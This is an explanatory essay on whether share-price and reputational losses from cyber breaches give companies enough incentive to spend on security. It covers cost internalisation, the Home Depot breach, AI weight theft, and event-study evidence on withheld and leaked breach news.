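# Share-price and reputational penalties for cyber breaches as a measure of companies' security incentives

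## Who bears the cost of a breach, and why it affects security spending

A cyber breach happens when someone gets into a company's computers, or takes data from them, without permission. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, the Council of Economic Advisers (2018), a group of economists who advise the US president, estimated that breaches and other hostile cyber activity did between $57 billion and $109 billion of damage in the United States in 2016. Companies can make breaches rarer by spending money on security, and they largely decide for themselves how much to spend. Does a breach cost the company that suffers it enough to make it spend as much on prevention as society would want?

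Economists divide the harm from a breach into the *private cost*, which falls on the breached company and its owners, and the *external cost*, which falls on others, such as customers, other firms or the public. A company *internalises* a cost when it bears that cost itself and so takes it into account when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Lawsuits, fines and contracts can turn at least part of an external cost into a private one.

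### Following the money after one breach

Between April and September 2014, hackers used a vendor's login to enter the payment systems of Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain. They put malware on its checkout devices and stole about 53 million email addresses and the details of about 56 million payment cards.

Home Depot's shareholders were the first to pay for its breach. In its annual report for fiscal 2015, the company reported $261 million of breach expenses up to the end of January 2016, including investigators, lawyers, extra call-centre staff, credit monitoring for customers, and money set aside for claims. It expected insurers to cover $100 million of that. The cost kept growing, and the Council of Economic Advisers later put it at roughly $300 million, or $200 million after insurance. Home Depot earned $7.0 billion in fiscal 2015 alone, and its earnings per share of $5.46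 were about six cents lower than they would have been without the breach.

Card issuers refunded the fraudulent charges, which limited customers' financial losses. *Home Depot to Pay Banks $25 Million in Data Breach Settlement* (Roberts, 2017) reported that Home Depot agreed to a $19.5 million settlement with customers. That is about 35 cents per compromised card. Customers' lost time and privacy are much harder to price, and American law had not settled what a company owes people for the loss of their data itself.

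The refunds moved the loss to the banks, which also had to replace the cards. In *Home Depot Data Breach Cost Credit Unions Nearly $60 Million* (2014), the trade group CUNA reported survey results showing that the breach cost credit unions (lenders owned by their members) $8.02 per affected card, including $4.89 for fraud and $2.64 for issuing new cards. At about $8 a card, the cost to all card issuers comes to $440 million, the figure that the Council of Economic Advisers used. Home Depot paid back some of this, with at least $134.5 million going to groups of card networks and banks and another $25 million to dozens of banks in 2017. Roberts explained that banks recovered much more than shoppers because banks could point to specific fraudulent transactions and lost fees, whereas shoppers had already been refunded.

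On these figures, Home Depot bore about 36% of the card issuers' losses. That percentage is uncertain because CUNA was pressing Congress to make merchants pay for breaches, only 544 credit unions supplied usable answers, and big banks may well replace cards more cheaply than small lenders do. If the true cost were $4 a card, the share would be about 70%.

The Home Depot breach caused something like $580 million in losses, plus whatever customers lost beyond their settlement. Home Depot's owners bore $200 million, its insurers $100 million, and the card issuers $280 million. Adding Home Depot's $300 million to the issuers' $440 million would overstate the total, because the settlements of about $160 million would count twice, once as Home Depot's expense and once as the issuers' loss.

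The hackers got into Home Depot's systems through a vendor, so part of Home Depot's own loss was an external cost of the vendor's weak security. A company can therefore bear the costs of other firms' weak security as well as impose costs on others through its own.

The share of the external cost that the legal system shifts back onto companies surely varies with how easily victims can prove their losses. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to gauge both the size of the external effects and the share that companies internalise.

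### The spending rule

A company that looks only at its own costs should keep spending on security until one more dollar reduces its expected loss (the probability of a breach times the company's own loss from it) by one dollar. After that point, each extra dollar saves less than a dollar.

In symbols, let z be the amount spent on security, p(z) the probability of a breach at that level of spending, L the private loss from a breach and E the external loss. The company wants to minimise z + p(z) × L, its spending plus its expected loss. Write p′(z) for the change in probability that one more dollar brings, which is a negative number. The company's best choice is then the z at which

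−p′(z) × L = 1.

Someone who cared about everybody's losses equally would add the external loss and choose the z at which

−p′(z) × (L + E) = 1.

The first dollars spent on security usually do more good than later ones, so p falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Under that assumption, a positive E always makes the second z larger than the first, provided some spending is worthwhile. The Council of Economic Advisers likewise concluded that companies that ignore external costs will "rationally underinvest" in security. This can happen even when managers are careful and well informed.

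Suppose, for illustration, that a company's probability of a breach is 20% if it spends nothing on security and 20% ÷ (1 + z) if it spends z million dollars.

| Private loss (L) | External loss (E) | What the company spends | What would minimise everyone's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| $20 million | $60 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| $80 million | $1,200 million | $3 million | $15 million |

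In the row with a $60 million external loss, spending the additional $2 million would cut the probability of a breach from 10% to 5% and reduce expected harm by $4 million. The company would save only $1 million of that, less than the $2 million it would spend, so it limits its security spending to $1 million.

The table also shows why a small penalty alone is weak evidence that a company underspends on security. A company that loses $20 million in a breach spends $1 million whether or not anyone else is harmed. If nobody else is, $1 million is the right amount and a regulator has nothing to fix. A *market failure* occurs when companies that each act sensibly in their own interest leave society worse off than it could be. Here, that requires a gap between the private harm and the total harm, which cannot be determined from the private harm alone. A large penalty does not rule out underspending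 either, since the company in the bottom row faces a penalty four times as large as the others and underspends by far the most.

Low spending is weak evidence for a similar reason. Gordon and Loeb, whose 2002 model is the standard starting point in this field, found that the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting, because protecting it could cost too much. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises that result and a better-known one, that a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss from a breach. In a 2015 extension of the model, external losses likewise justify additional spending of at most 37% of the expected external loss.

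Both limits depend on the assumed shape of p, but they show roughly how much money is at stake. Suppose a retailer faced a 10% chance of a breach that would cost others $280 million, the amount Home Depot's card issuers may have lost. The expected external loss would be $28 million, and the retailer would underspend by at most about $10 million. That is a modest sum for a chain that earns billions a year, and the gap becomes alarming only when E is many times L.

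Cheap internet-connected devices come close to that case. Manufacturers often skimp on security to get products out quickly. In 2016 attackers took over large numbers of devices that still had their factory passwords, joined them into a network called Mirai, and used it to flood the internet company Dyn with traffic. For much of a day people had trouble reaching Twitter, Netflix, Amazon and other sites. The attack directly harmed Dyn, the websites and their users, but it did not target the companies that had chosen the weak passwords.

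A firm that doesn't bear the full cost of a breach may take on too much risky activity as well as spend too little on security. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of how much capable AI firms choose to deploy, expresses the expected social damage from a breach as (1 + e) × p × L, where p × L is the firm's expected private loss and e is the external loss per dollar of private loss. (On the figures above, Home Depot's e would be a little under 1 before insurance.) In the model, a firm that escapes part of the damage may deploy more AI than is socially best, and a rule about security spending alone would not correct that.

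### When a shareholder's loss is a rival's gain

So far L has stood for real harm, but some of what shareholders lose is transferred to others. If an attack takes an online shop down and its customers move permanently to a competitor, the shop's owners lose future profits and the competitor's owners gain them. Society loses only the difference, for instance if the competitor is a bit worse or more expensive, plus the trouble of switching.

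Gains to rivals can reverse the usual conclusion that companies underspend on security. If $15 million of the $20 million private loss in the earlier example is profit that a rival picks up, the total harm is only $5 million. With the same invented probabilities, the company still spends $1 million on security, while the amount that minimises everyone's combined costs is zero. The rival's gain acts as a negative external cost, so E has to be the harm to outsiders minus their gains. A company underspends only if E is positive.

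Rivals do not always gain from a breach, though. In 2017 the credit-reporting agency Equifax disclosed a breach of more than 140 million people's records. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that a portfolio of its closest competitors, TransUnion and Experian, lost more than 18% relative to the market over the next seven trading days, and that a portfolio of four other firms with business links to Equifax lost over 9%. The council attributed the losses to consumers freezing their credit files at all three agencies and to investors expecting tighter regulation of the whole industry. These losses do not exactly measure social harm, since regulation that costs the agencies money may benefit consumers.

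### What changes when the stolen thing is an AI model

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND, an American research institute, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that they encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Producing the weights takes large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and an attacker who obtains them can exploit that work without having paid for it.

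*Weight theft* means the unauthorised copying of a developer's model weights. The term is slightly misleading, because the developer keeps the original files and can go on running the model and selling access to it. Nor does anyone have to reissue payment cards, as happens after a theft of card data.

The developer loses exclusivity. The Council of Economic Advisers made this point about stolen intellectual property in general, noting that the owner loses its monopoly on its findings because a competitor may now have and use them. The developer suffers actual harm when someone uses the copy to take its business, or when investors and customers hear about the theft and react, and either may take a long time. The victim may never discover the copying, and legal action against a foreign thief can cost a great deal and achieve nothing.

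The external cost depends on who has the copy and what they do with it. A competitor who runs the model in its own products takes sales from the developer, which is largely a transfer of the kind just described. Someone who removes the model's safeguards and uses it to attack third parties harms people who may have no dealings with the developer. Those people would probably struggle to show that a stolen copy caused their losses, whereas Home Depot's banks were paid because they could prove theirs. So the private cost of weight theft could be small while the external cost is large, both could be small, or the developer could suffer a heavy commercial loss that is mostly a rival's gain, and the definitions alone can't settle which.

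### Three places to look for the private cost

Researchers can't measure L directly, so they estimate it from share prices, customers' behaviour and executives' careers. All three are evidence of the costs to the breached company. Estimating the costs to others requires different evidence, such as surveys of the banks that replaced the cards.

Share prices offer the broadest measure of what a breach costs a company's owners. An event study estimates the effect of news on a company's value from unusual movements in its share price. In principle, the estimate covers all the losses investors expect from the breach, including future lawsuits and future lost sales.

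Customers' behaviour after a breach can show where a company's losses come from. If its *churn* (the share of customers who leave in a given period) jumps, the breach has damaged its reputation and the company has a commercial reason to protect customers' data. If customers stay, most of the private cost must come from elsewhere, such as legal claims and repairs. Home Depot's customers seem to have stayed, since Fortune (2014) reported that the number of transactions grew in every month of the quarter in which the breach became public.

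Managers' careers affect security spending because managers set the budgets, and their interests can differ from those of shareholders. A chief executive who might lose a job or a bonus over a breach that barely lowers the share price has reason to spend more on security than the company's losses justify. One who expects to keep both after an expensive breach has less reason to spend than shareholders would like.

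## Event studies of share prices after a breach

A share price can fall on the day of a breach announcement for unrelated reasons, such as a decline in the whole market. An event study removes the part of the price change that market movements explain and attributes the rest to the news.

### How the calculation works

The researcher starts by fixing the date on which investors learned of the breach, since they can't react to it before then. That date can be months after hackers entered the company's systems. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, used the date of the company's press release or of the first report in the major financial media, and checked it against blogs and social media.

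Next comes an estimate of how the share normally moves. A *return* is the percentage change in a share's value over a day. For each of 100 or more earlier trading days, the researcher records the share's return, R, and the return of a market index such as the S&P 500, Rm, and finds the line that fits them best:

R = a + b × Rm.

Here b measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and a is its average daily return when the market is flat. The days used to estimate them must end before the announcement, or the breach would distort the estimate of normal behaviour. *The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2021) used 120 trading days that ended just before the days being studied. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used 250 and left a gap of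 50.

The fitted line gives an expected return for the day of the announcement. The share's actual return minus this expected return is its *abnormal return*. Suppose b is 1.2, a is zero and the market rises by 0.5% that day. The share's expected return is then 0.6%. If the share actually falls by 0.8%, its abnormal return is −0.8% − 0.6% = −1.4%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $700 million, compared with $400 million if the loss is measured from the fall in the share price alone.

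News of a breach can leak early, and investors can be slow to react, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, called the *event window*, to get the *cumulative abnormal return* (CAR). A three-day window normally runs from day −1 to day +1, where day 0 is the announcement day. If the company in the example also had abnormal returns of −0.2% the day before and +0.3% the day after, its CAR would be −1.3%, a loss of $650 million. A wider window captures more of a slow reaction but also includes the effects of more unrelated news.

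One company's CAR is very weak evidence. In the sample of Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, three-day CARs ranged from −28% to +33%, and nobody would credit a cyberattack with a 33% gain. Averaging over many companies cancels much of this noise. How much remains depends on the spread of the individual CARs and on the number of events, N:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √N.

The standard deviation in that sample was 3.8 percentage points across 776 events, which gives a standard error of 0.14 points. The average CAR of −0.30% is therefore about 2.2 standard errors below zero, just past the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. The plausible range is roughly −0.57% to −0.04%. With the same standard deviation but only 43 events, the standard error would be 0.58 points, and a true average fall of 0.3% would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

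Many researchers refine the fitted line. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, for example, also allowed for the way shares in small companies, and shares that are cheap relative to book value, tend to move differently from the rest. Ford and colleagues cite several studies in which such refinements hardly changed the results. The choice of comparison may matter more. Some researchers compare each breached company with similar companies that had no breach, and Ford and colleagues suggest that this could explain why these researchers find smaller losses.

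### Two decades of estimates

Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) did much to start this line of research with a study of newspaper-reported breaches at listed American companies. According to a table of earlier results in *Is Ransomware an Economically Distinct Attack Type?*, by Gurjar, Manatova and colleagues, the study covered 43 breaches between 1995 and 2000. The average three-day CAR was about −1.9%, which was not statistically significant. For breaches in which intruders had reached confidential data, the average was about −5.4% and highly significant, while the other breaches produced no significant reaction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission cited the paper twenty years later in its rule on disclosing cyber incidents, according to the University of North Dakota's *Nistler CoBPA Faculty Research* (2023).

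Other early work suggested losses of about the same size. *Regulation of data breach publication* describes an analysis by Cavusoglu and colleagues of 66 breaches between 1996 and 2001, in which the average company lost 2.1% of its market value within two days.

Studies with larger samples have mostly found smaller losses. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) examined 827 disclosures from 417 American companies and found an average loss of less than 0.3% in the days around disclosure, relative to matched companies. *HACKED* (Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,716 cyberattacks and privacy violations around the world, taken from RepRisk, a commercial database of news about corporate misconduct and other risks. Average returns fell by 0.24% on the day of the news and the day after. As a check, the study repeated the calculation for the same companies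 six months later, when there was no such news, and found nothing unusual.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also used RepRisk data, but studied only companies listed in the United States. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the news.

| Study | Sample | Event window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 43 US breaches, 1995–2000 | Three days | −1.9% (not significant) |
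| Tosun | 58 first breaches at US companies, 2004–2019 | Three to seven days | About −1.9% |
| Richardson and colleagues | 827 US disclosures | A few days | A loss of less than 0.3% |
| Ford and colleagues | 44 European breaches, 2017–2019 | Day 0 to day +2 | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Gurjar and colleagues | 44 ransomware attacks, 2016–2024 | Three days | −0.16% (not significant) |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 1,716 incidents worldwide, 2011–2022 | Day 0 to day +1 | −0.24% |
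| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 US news reports, 2012–2022 | Three days | −0.30% |

Tosun's estimate is several times larger than the others from this century, probably in large part because of the cases he chose. He began with 267 attacks and dropped accidental leaks, frauds, lost records and all follow-up news. That left 58 major incidents, each the first for its company. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample, 584 of the 776 reports concerned companies for which RepRisk had already recorded a similar incident. Investors presumably learn less from later reports about a company's security than from the first. Both estimates may therefore be right, with about 2% applying to a major, surprising breach and about 0.3% to an average report of bad cyber news.

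Even within Tosun's study, the estimated fall in share price depends on the method. When he compared the daily returns of breached companies with those of 111 similar companies, the clearest difference came on the day after the announcement, when the breached companies' returns were 0.88 percentage points lower.

Ebrahimi and Eshghi (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the factors influencing the impact of security breach announcements*, pooled 63 studies covering 20,936 announcements. They found a significant overall fall in share returns, which varied with the type and date of the breach, the country and the size of the company. The number of separate breaches must be well below 20,936, because many researchers draw on the same few databases and the same famous incident can appear in dozens of studies. Still, the pooled result would be hard to explain if investors didn't care about breaches at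 all. Maréchal and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, report no significant market-wide effect after statistical corrections, although data breaches alone still averaged −1.3%.

It is much less clear whether the reaction has grown or shrunk over time, because the trend changes direction with the sample. *Regulation of data breach publication* describes a study by Yayla and Hu in which investors reacted less to breaches after 2000 than to earlier ones, and another by McShane and Nguyen in which reactions worsened from 2007 to 2013 and then faded. Akyildirim and colleagues found almost the opposite of McShane and Nguyen, with no significant effect before 2016 and a fall in every year afterwards. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found almost no reaction before June 2015 and a fall of 0.33% after it, but only 81 of their reports came from the earlier period.

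*Data breaches harm companies, but not in the way you might think*, a summary on the website of California State University, Long Beach, suggests that the small effect Richardson and his co-authors found helps to explain why so few big firms spend heavily on cyber defence. The summary quotes Jason Spaltro, a head of information security at Sony, who called it "a valid business decision to accept the risk" and said he would not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss. In his own summary, Richardson added that the average company's expected loss appears to be smaller than the cost of preventing breaches.

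Spaltro was applying the spending rule from the previous section, and he was right given his numbers. But an event study estimates only one of the quantities in that rule, the loss if a breach happens. Richardson's conclusion also depends on how likely a breach is and how much another million dollars of security would reduce that probability, which an event study can't measure.

### Differences between breaches

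Campbell and colleagues' contrast between confidential and other data is the best-known finding about types of breach. It makes sense because a stolen customer file can lead to lawsuits and lost business, while a defaced website is mostly an embarrassment. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou complicated this finding in 2011 with a longer run of data. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* summarises their results as showing that the largest falls came after attacks on *availability*, meaning attacks that stop a system from working. An outage costs a company sales straight away, whereas the cost of leaked data depends on what other people do with it.

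The market's reaction also seems to depend on whose data was lost. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, looked for a reputational penalty, which is a loss of market value beyond the direct costs of the breach. Companies that lost customers' information suffered none on average, but those that lost employees' information did. Tanimura and Wehrly concluded that direct costs are the main deterrent. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) reviews another study, in which data breaches brought an average abnormal return of about −0.37%. Payment-card breaches did more damage than other kinds, especially when they were large. That fits the case of Home Depot, which had to compensate card issuers.

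Much of the cost of ransomware falls directly on the company attacked. Attackers lock its files and demand payment to release them. The company must either pay or rebuild its systems, and it often loses sales in the meantime. Gurjar and colleagues give the example of two casino companies. Caesars paid $15 million in ransom. MGM refused to pay and spent nearly $10 million on recovery, but reported a $100 million loss from the interruption to its business. Ransomware is therefore a useful test of whether investors punish companies for costs that fall on the companies themselves. If investors do, ransomware should produce larger share-price falls than a leak that mainly hurts customers.

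Gurjar and colleagues found no clear fall in share prices after 44 ransomware attacks. The average three-day CAR was −0.16%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero, and it was +1.07% when they widened the window to two days either side of the disclosure. But the sample is small. If these companies' shares vary as much as those in the study by Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, a sample of 44 could easily miss a true average fall of 1%. Even a $100 million loss like MGM's would be only 0.2% of the value of a $50 billion company.

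On average, manufacturers lost about 2% over three days, technology and communications companies lost 0.26%, and companies that sell directly to consumers gained 1.1%. The result for manufacturers is plausible because a halted production line is expensive, but it comes from only ten companies. The technology and communications companies gained nearly 7% over eleven days, and I would be wary of attributing that gain to ransomware.

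 Gurjar and colleagues doubt it as well, and point to the strong growth of technology shares in general.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies in finance, energy and retail had three-day CARs 0.84 percentage points lower than the rest, after allowing for size, profitability and other characteristics. They also found that share prices fell by about 1.45 percentage points more at companies with strong privacy policies than at those with weak ones. They attribute this to investors feeling let down by companies they had trusted. Another possibility is that companies write strong privacy policies because they hold a lot of sensitive data, and so have more to lose from a breach.

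Two studies that use the same database disagree about whether a first breach is worse than a repeat:

| | First incident | Repeat incident |
|---|---|---|
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (three days) | −0.79% | −0.14% |
| Akyildirim and colleagues (day 0 to day +1) | −0.16% | −0.29% |

Both results are plausible, because a first breach is more of a surprise and a second suggests that the company failed to learn from the first. The samples also differ, since Akyildirim and colleagues included privacy violations and companies outside the United States. But the difference of 0.65 points in the American study is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, because its standard error, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.36 points.

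Companies lost more value when a breach was widely reported, but the difference was small in one of the two studies. In the American study, companies lost 0.41% of their market value when outlets with a wide reach reported the breach and 0.05% when only minor ones did. In the worldwide study, the figures were 0.22% and 0.19%. Even a large gap would not prove that publicity causes the loss, because national newspapers choose to cover the most important breaches.

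There is weak evidence that share prices fall further after more severe breaches. Akyildirim and colleagues measured falls of 0.32% after more severe incidents and 0.24% after milder ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali had only 18 severe cases, in which shares fell 0.50% on the day, compared with 0.14% in the other cases. Over three days, however, the average fall was smaller in the severe cases.

### Large dollar averages from small percentages

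Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali put the average loss at $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. These amounts are large even though the average falls were only 0.15% and 0.30%, because the percentages are multiplied by the companies' average market value of $206 billion.

Very few companies are worth $206 billion. Companies in the sample were worth between $120 million and $2.3 trillion, and a few very large companies can raise an average far above the typical value. Suppose that ten companies are breached, nine worth $5 billion each and one worth $2 trillion, and that all their shares fall by 0.3%. The nine lose $15 million each and the largest loses $6 billion. The mean loss is about $614 million, while the *median*, the middle value when the losses are ranked, is $15 million.

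Multiplying the average percentage fall by the average market value also assumes that large and small companies' shares fall by the same percentage. If the giant's shares don't move at all, the average fall is 0.27% and the average market value is still $204.5 billion, which gives a mean loss of $552 million. The true mean loss is $13.5 million.

This second problem may well affect the $619 million average. When Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali split the widely reported incidents by company size, share prices fell 0.79% in the smaller half and 0.06% in the larger half, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Tosun found the opposite, with bigger falls at larger companies, but his sample included few small ones. If the largest companies' shares do fall by less, the true average loss is well below $619 million.

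Extreme cases can also skew average percentage returns. Ford and colleagues began with 45 European breaches but excluded one extreme case, the currency-exchange company Travelex, which had a three-day CAR of −75%. The average for the other 44 was +0.1%, and only 39% of the companies fell relative to the market. Including Travelex would lower the average to about −1.6%, even though most of the companies gained. Akyildirim and colleagues likewise found returns of −6% or worse in the bottom 1% of cases.

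The mean is the right average for deciding how much to spend on security, because the expected loss includes rare catastrophes. But a company has to apply it to its own size. For a company worth $50 billion, a fall of 0.3% is $150 million, and if the chance of a breach is 10% a year, the expected loss is $15 million a year. That could justify a decent security budget. For a company worth $5 billion, the same calculation gives an expected loss of $1.5 million a year.

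### Temporary and lasting falls

Only a lasting fall in the share price costs a long-term owner money, and only that part of the fall belongs in the private loss that should guide security spending. Someone who plans to hold a share for ten years loses nothing if its price drops by 0.3% and recovers a fortnight later. Anyone who sells in between loses money, but the buyer gains the same amount. A temporary fall can still hurt a company that has to issue new shares while the price is down.

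Several researchers report that the falls are temporary. Tosun found heavy selling on the day of the announcement, the clearest price drop on the day after, and a jump in Google searches for the companies. He found no effect on returns after one, three or five years. He concluded that the burst of attention explains the short-lived reaction and that investors later reconsider. In *Do security breaches matter?*, Michel et al. studied announcements between 2005 and 2017. They found negative returns just before an announcement and positive returns after it, which often more than made up for the fall.

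Akyildirim and colleagues describe returns as going back to their earlier level within about ten days, but share prices may not have recovered. If a share falls by 0.24% and then has normal returns, its price remains 0.24% lower than it would have been. To regain the loss, it needs a period of above-normal returns.

The question is more pressing because their equation appears to estimate an average difference per day, which would make the two-day loss closer to 0.5%. They also found that returns were 0.05% below normal over the three months after widely reported incidents. If that is a daily shortfall, it would add up to about 3% over 60 trading days.

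The fading effect in the study by Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali is also weak evidence of recovery. Over 21 days, the average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was −0.19% and no longer statistically significant. The standard error had grown to about 0.33 percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of −0.84% to +0.46%. That range is consistent with a full recovery, no recovery, or a loss that more than doubled.

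Longer windows are noisier. If daily movements are roughly independent, the standard deviation of CARs grows with the square root of the number of days, so 3.8 points over three days becomes about 35 points over a year of 250 trading days. With 58 companies, as in Tosun's study, the standard error is about 4.6 points, and a lasting loss of 5% could go unnoticed. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* reviews work by Lending and colleagues, who found that breached companies trailed by 3.5% over the following year. Tosun's result doesn't contradict theirs, since his sample was too small to detect a loss of that size.

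Where long-run data are this poor, theory can help estimate the lasting loss. If investors use public information well, the price after the announcement already reflects the future costs they expect. Traders who could predict a rebound would buy the share early, raising its price and removing the rebound. On this view, the fall over the first few days is the best available estimate of the lasting loss, and a long window mainly adds noise.

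The method's weak point is its assumption that investors can estimate the eventual cost of a breach within days. Home Depot was still settling with banks in 2017, more than two years after its breach became public. In a large sample, estimates that are too high for some companies and too low for others cancel out. But if investors consistently underestimate the cost, breached companies' shares will lag for months as the bills arrive, and a three-day window will miss most of the cost.

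## Why event studies can misstate the cost

Some evidence suggests that investors underestimate the cost of a breach at first. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 38 companies that later put a dollar figure on the damage from a cyberattack. Each extra dollar of damage was associated with an extra fall in the company's market value of about 38 cents by three trading days after investors learned of the attack, and $1.19 by 30 trading days. On these numbers, a short window misses more than half of the loss. The sample is small, though, and the estimate for the longer window is less precise.

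Investors' slow reactions are only one reason an average fall of 0.3% could be wrong. Event studies also leave out breaches that stay secret and companies without a share price. Even when the average is right, it can look more certain than it is.

### Breaches that stay secret

An event study can only measure the effect of breaches that are announced. A company that never notices an intruder can't announce the breach, and one that does may prefer to keep quiet, because lawsuits follow almost every public breach. Amir and colleagues found that American listed companies disclosed only about 300 attacks between 2010 and 2015, while the telecoms company Verizon counted more than 20,000 data breaches in the whole American private sector. Most of those 20,000 presumably hit unlisted companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

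If companies hide their worst breaches, the ones they disclose are unusually mild, and event studies understate the losses. Researchers can't observe breaches that stay hidden, so Amir and colleagues studied attacks that companies had kept quiet about until someone else exposed them.

They combined a commercial database of incidents at listed companies with a public collection of incident reports from Verizon and about 70 other organisations. They then checked the dates against news reports and company filings. This gave them 276 attacks on 156 companies, which they sorted by how the news came out:

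- In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
- In 47 cases the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing, and then an outsider revealed it. Amir and colleagues call these attacks *withheld*.
- In 86 cases an outsider revealed the attack and the company treated it as immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors.

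The outsiders included customers, card companies and sometimes the hackers. The American retailer Target counts as a withholding company because it confirmed the theft of 40 million customers' card details about three weeks after the breach, and only after others had discovered it.

For each attack, Amir and colleagues subtracted the market's return from the share's return, starting the day before investors learned of the attack.

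| | Attacks | Up to 3 trading days after | Up to 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 143 | −0.33% (not significant) | −0.72% (not significant) |
| Withheld | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Treated as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% (not significant) | +0.95% (not significant) |

Attacks that companies withheld cost shareholders four to five times as much as attacks they disclosed. When Amir and colleagues counted only companies that had withheld an attack for at least 14 days, the longer-run fall was 4.83%. Yet the average short-run return across all 276 attacks works out at −0.34%, very close to the averages in the largest event studies. A researcher who pooled these attacks would have found the usual small effect and missed the larger losses from withheld attacks.

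Withheld attacks also looked worse on measures other than the share price. The damage companies later reported averaged 1.8% of market value for 13 withheld attacks and 0.6% for 19 disclosed ones, although with so few attacks the difference could be due to chance. On a ten-point severity index, based on factors such as the type of data and the number of records stolen, withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed ones 4.3.

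That difference in severity is fairly modest for such a large difference in returns, and part of the extra fall is probably a penalty for concealment. Investors who learn that managers concealed one problem may wonder what else they are hiding. Gatzlaff and McCullough, in *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth*, studied 77 exposures of personal data between 2004 and 2006 and found worse reactions when companies were less forthcoming about the details. Among the 38 companies with damage figures, returns over the longer window were 4.9 percentage points lower for withheld attacks than for attacks treated as immaterial. After adjusting for damage, the gap was 2.8 points and no longer statistically significant.

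Amir and colleagues tried to isolate the concealment penalty by using differences between states' disclosure laws, which should affect whether a company conceals an attack but not how severe the attack is. In this test the penalty disappeared, and over the short window concealment seemed to raise share prices a great deal. But the laws predicted withholding only weakly, which can lead this kind of test to produce very inaccurate estimates. The companies that withheld attacks were also smaller, had fewer analysts following them and had more weaknesses in their financial controls. After Amir and colleagues allowed for these differences, withheld attacks still brought clearly larger falls in share prices.

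They also used the two averages to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company owns up. In the theory they borrow, investors who hear nothing mark the share down a little anyway, by the probability that the company is hiding an attack times the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager discloses an attack only if the truth would hurt less than this markdown, so the markdown is also the largest loss that anyone discloses. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that maximum, the maximum is twice their average, or 1.44%, and

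probability of a hidden attack = 1.44% ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%.

Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose only when investors already see about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. This estimate is much less certain than the 3.56% figure because it relies on an average loss for disclosed attacks that they couldn't distinguish from zero. Dropping the assumption of an even spread lowers the estimate to a minimum of 20%, and using companies' own damage figures instead of share prices raises it to 69%.

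The private loss in the spending rule is an average over all of a company's breaches, including those that never become public. A secret breach can do damage, for instance if a rival uses stolen designs to win sales, but it brings no lawsuits and no sudden fall in the share price. Suppose a hidden attack has a one-in-five chance of coming out and would cut the company's value by 3.6% if it did. The expected fall is then about 0.7%, the same as after an average disclosed attack. Event studies may therefore understate the harm from the worst attacks but overstate the loss expected by a company that thinks it can keep its breaches secret, and so overstate its reason to spend on security.

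### Leaks and other news

The share price may start to fall before a breach is officially disclosed. Executives, investigators and lawyers can know about it for weeks beforehand. If some of them sell shares, or talk to people who do, part of the fall happens before a three-day event window opens, and the measured loss is too small.

Such leaks could explain the share-price falls that Michel et al. reported before breach announcements in their study of the "shareholder puzzle". They describe their method in *The Shareholder Perspective on Security Breaches* (2019), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They started with 5,331 breaches between 2005 and early 2017 and found 344 at listed companies with usable data. They then calculated abnormal returns over ten windows, from ten days before the announcement to 20 days after it.

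The fall and rebound generally appeared only in the 85 cases that came out through the mainstream media. Michel and his co-authors suggest that the company controlled the timing in these cases, so insiders knew when the news would come. When a government body published the breach, insiders may not have known the date, and there was no clear pattern. Work by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) supports the idea of insider selling. They found significant trading by insiders at companies that withheld attacks, and less where state law clearly required disclosure.

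The rebound is harder to explain. Michel and his co-authors think investors may gain confidence that the company will now take security seriously. Investors may also be relieved that the official account is no worse than the rumours. Either way, a short window that includes the fall but not the recovery overstates the loss, which is the opposite of the bias from leaks. The finding is tentative because the sample has only 85 cases, and testing ten windows makes a chance pattern more likely.

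Other samples show no fall before the news. In Amir and colleagues' 2018 study, shares beat the market by 1% between the tenth and the second day before discovery. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* also reports a rise before the news, which Maréchal and colleagues suspect is due to fast-growing technology companies. If such a rise would have continued without the breach, an event study understates the loss. For example, if a share had been beating its expected return by 0.1 percentage points a day, a measured three-day fall of 0.8% would correspond to a true fall of 1.1%.

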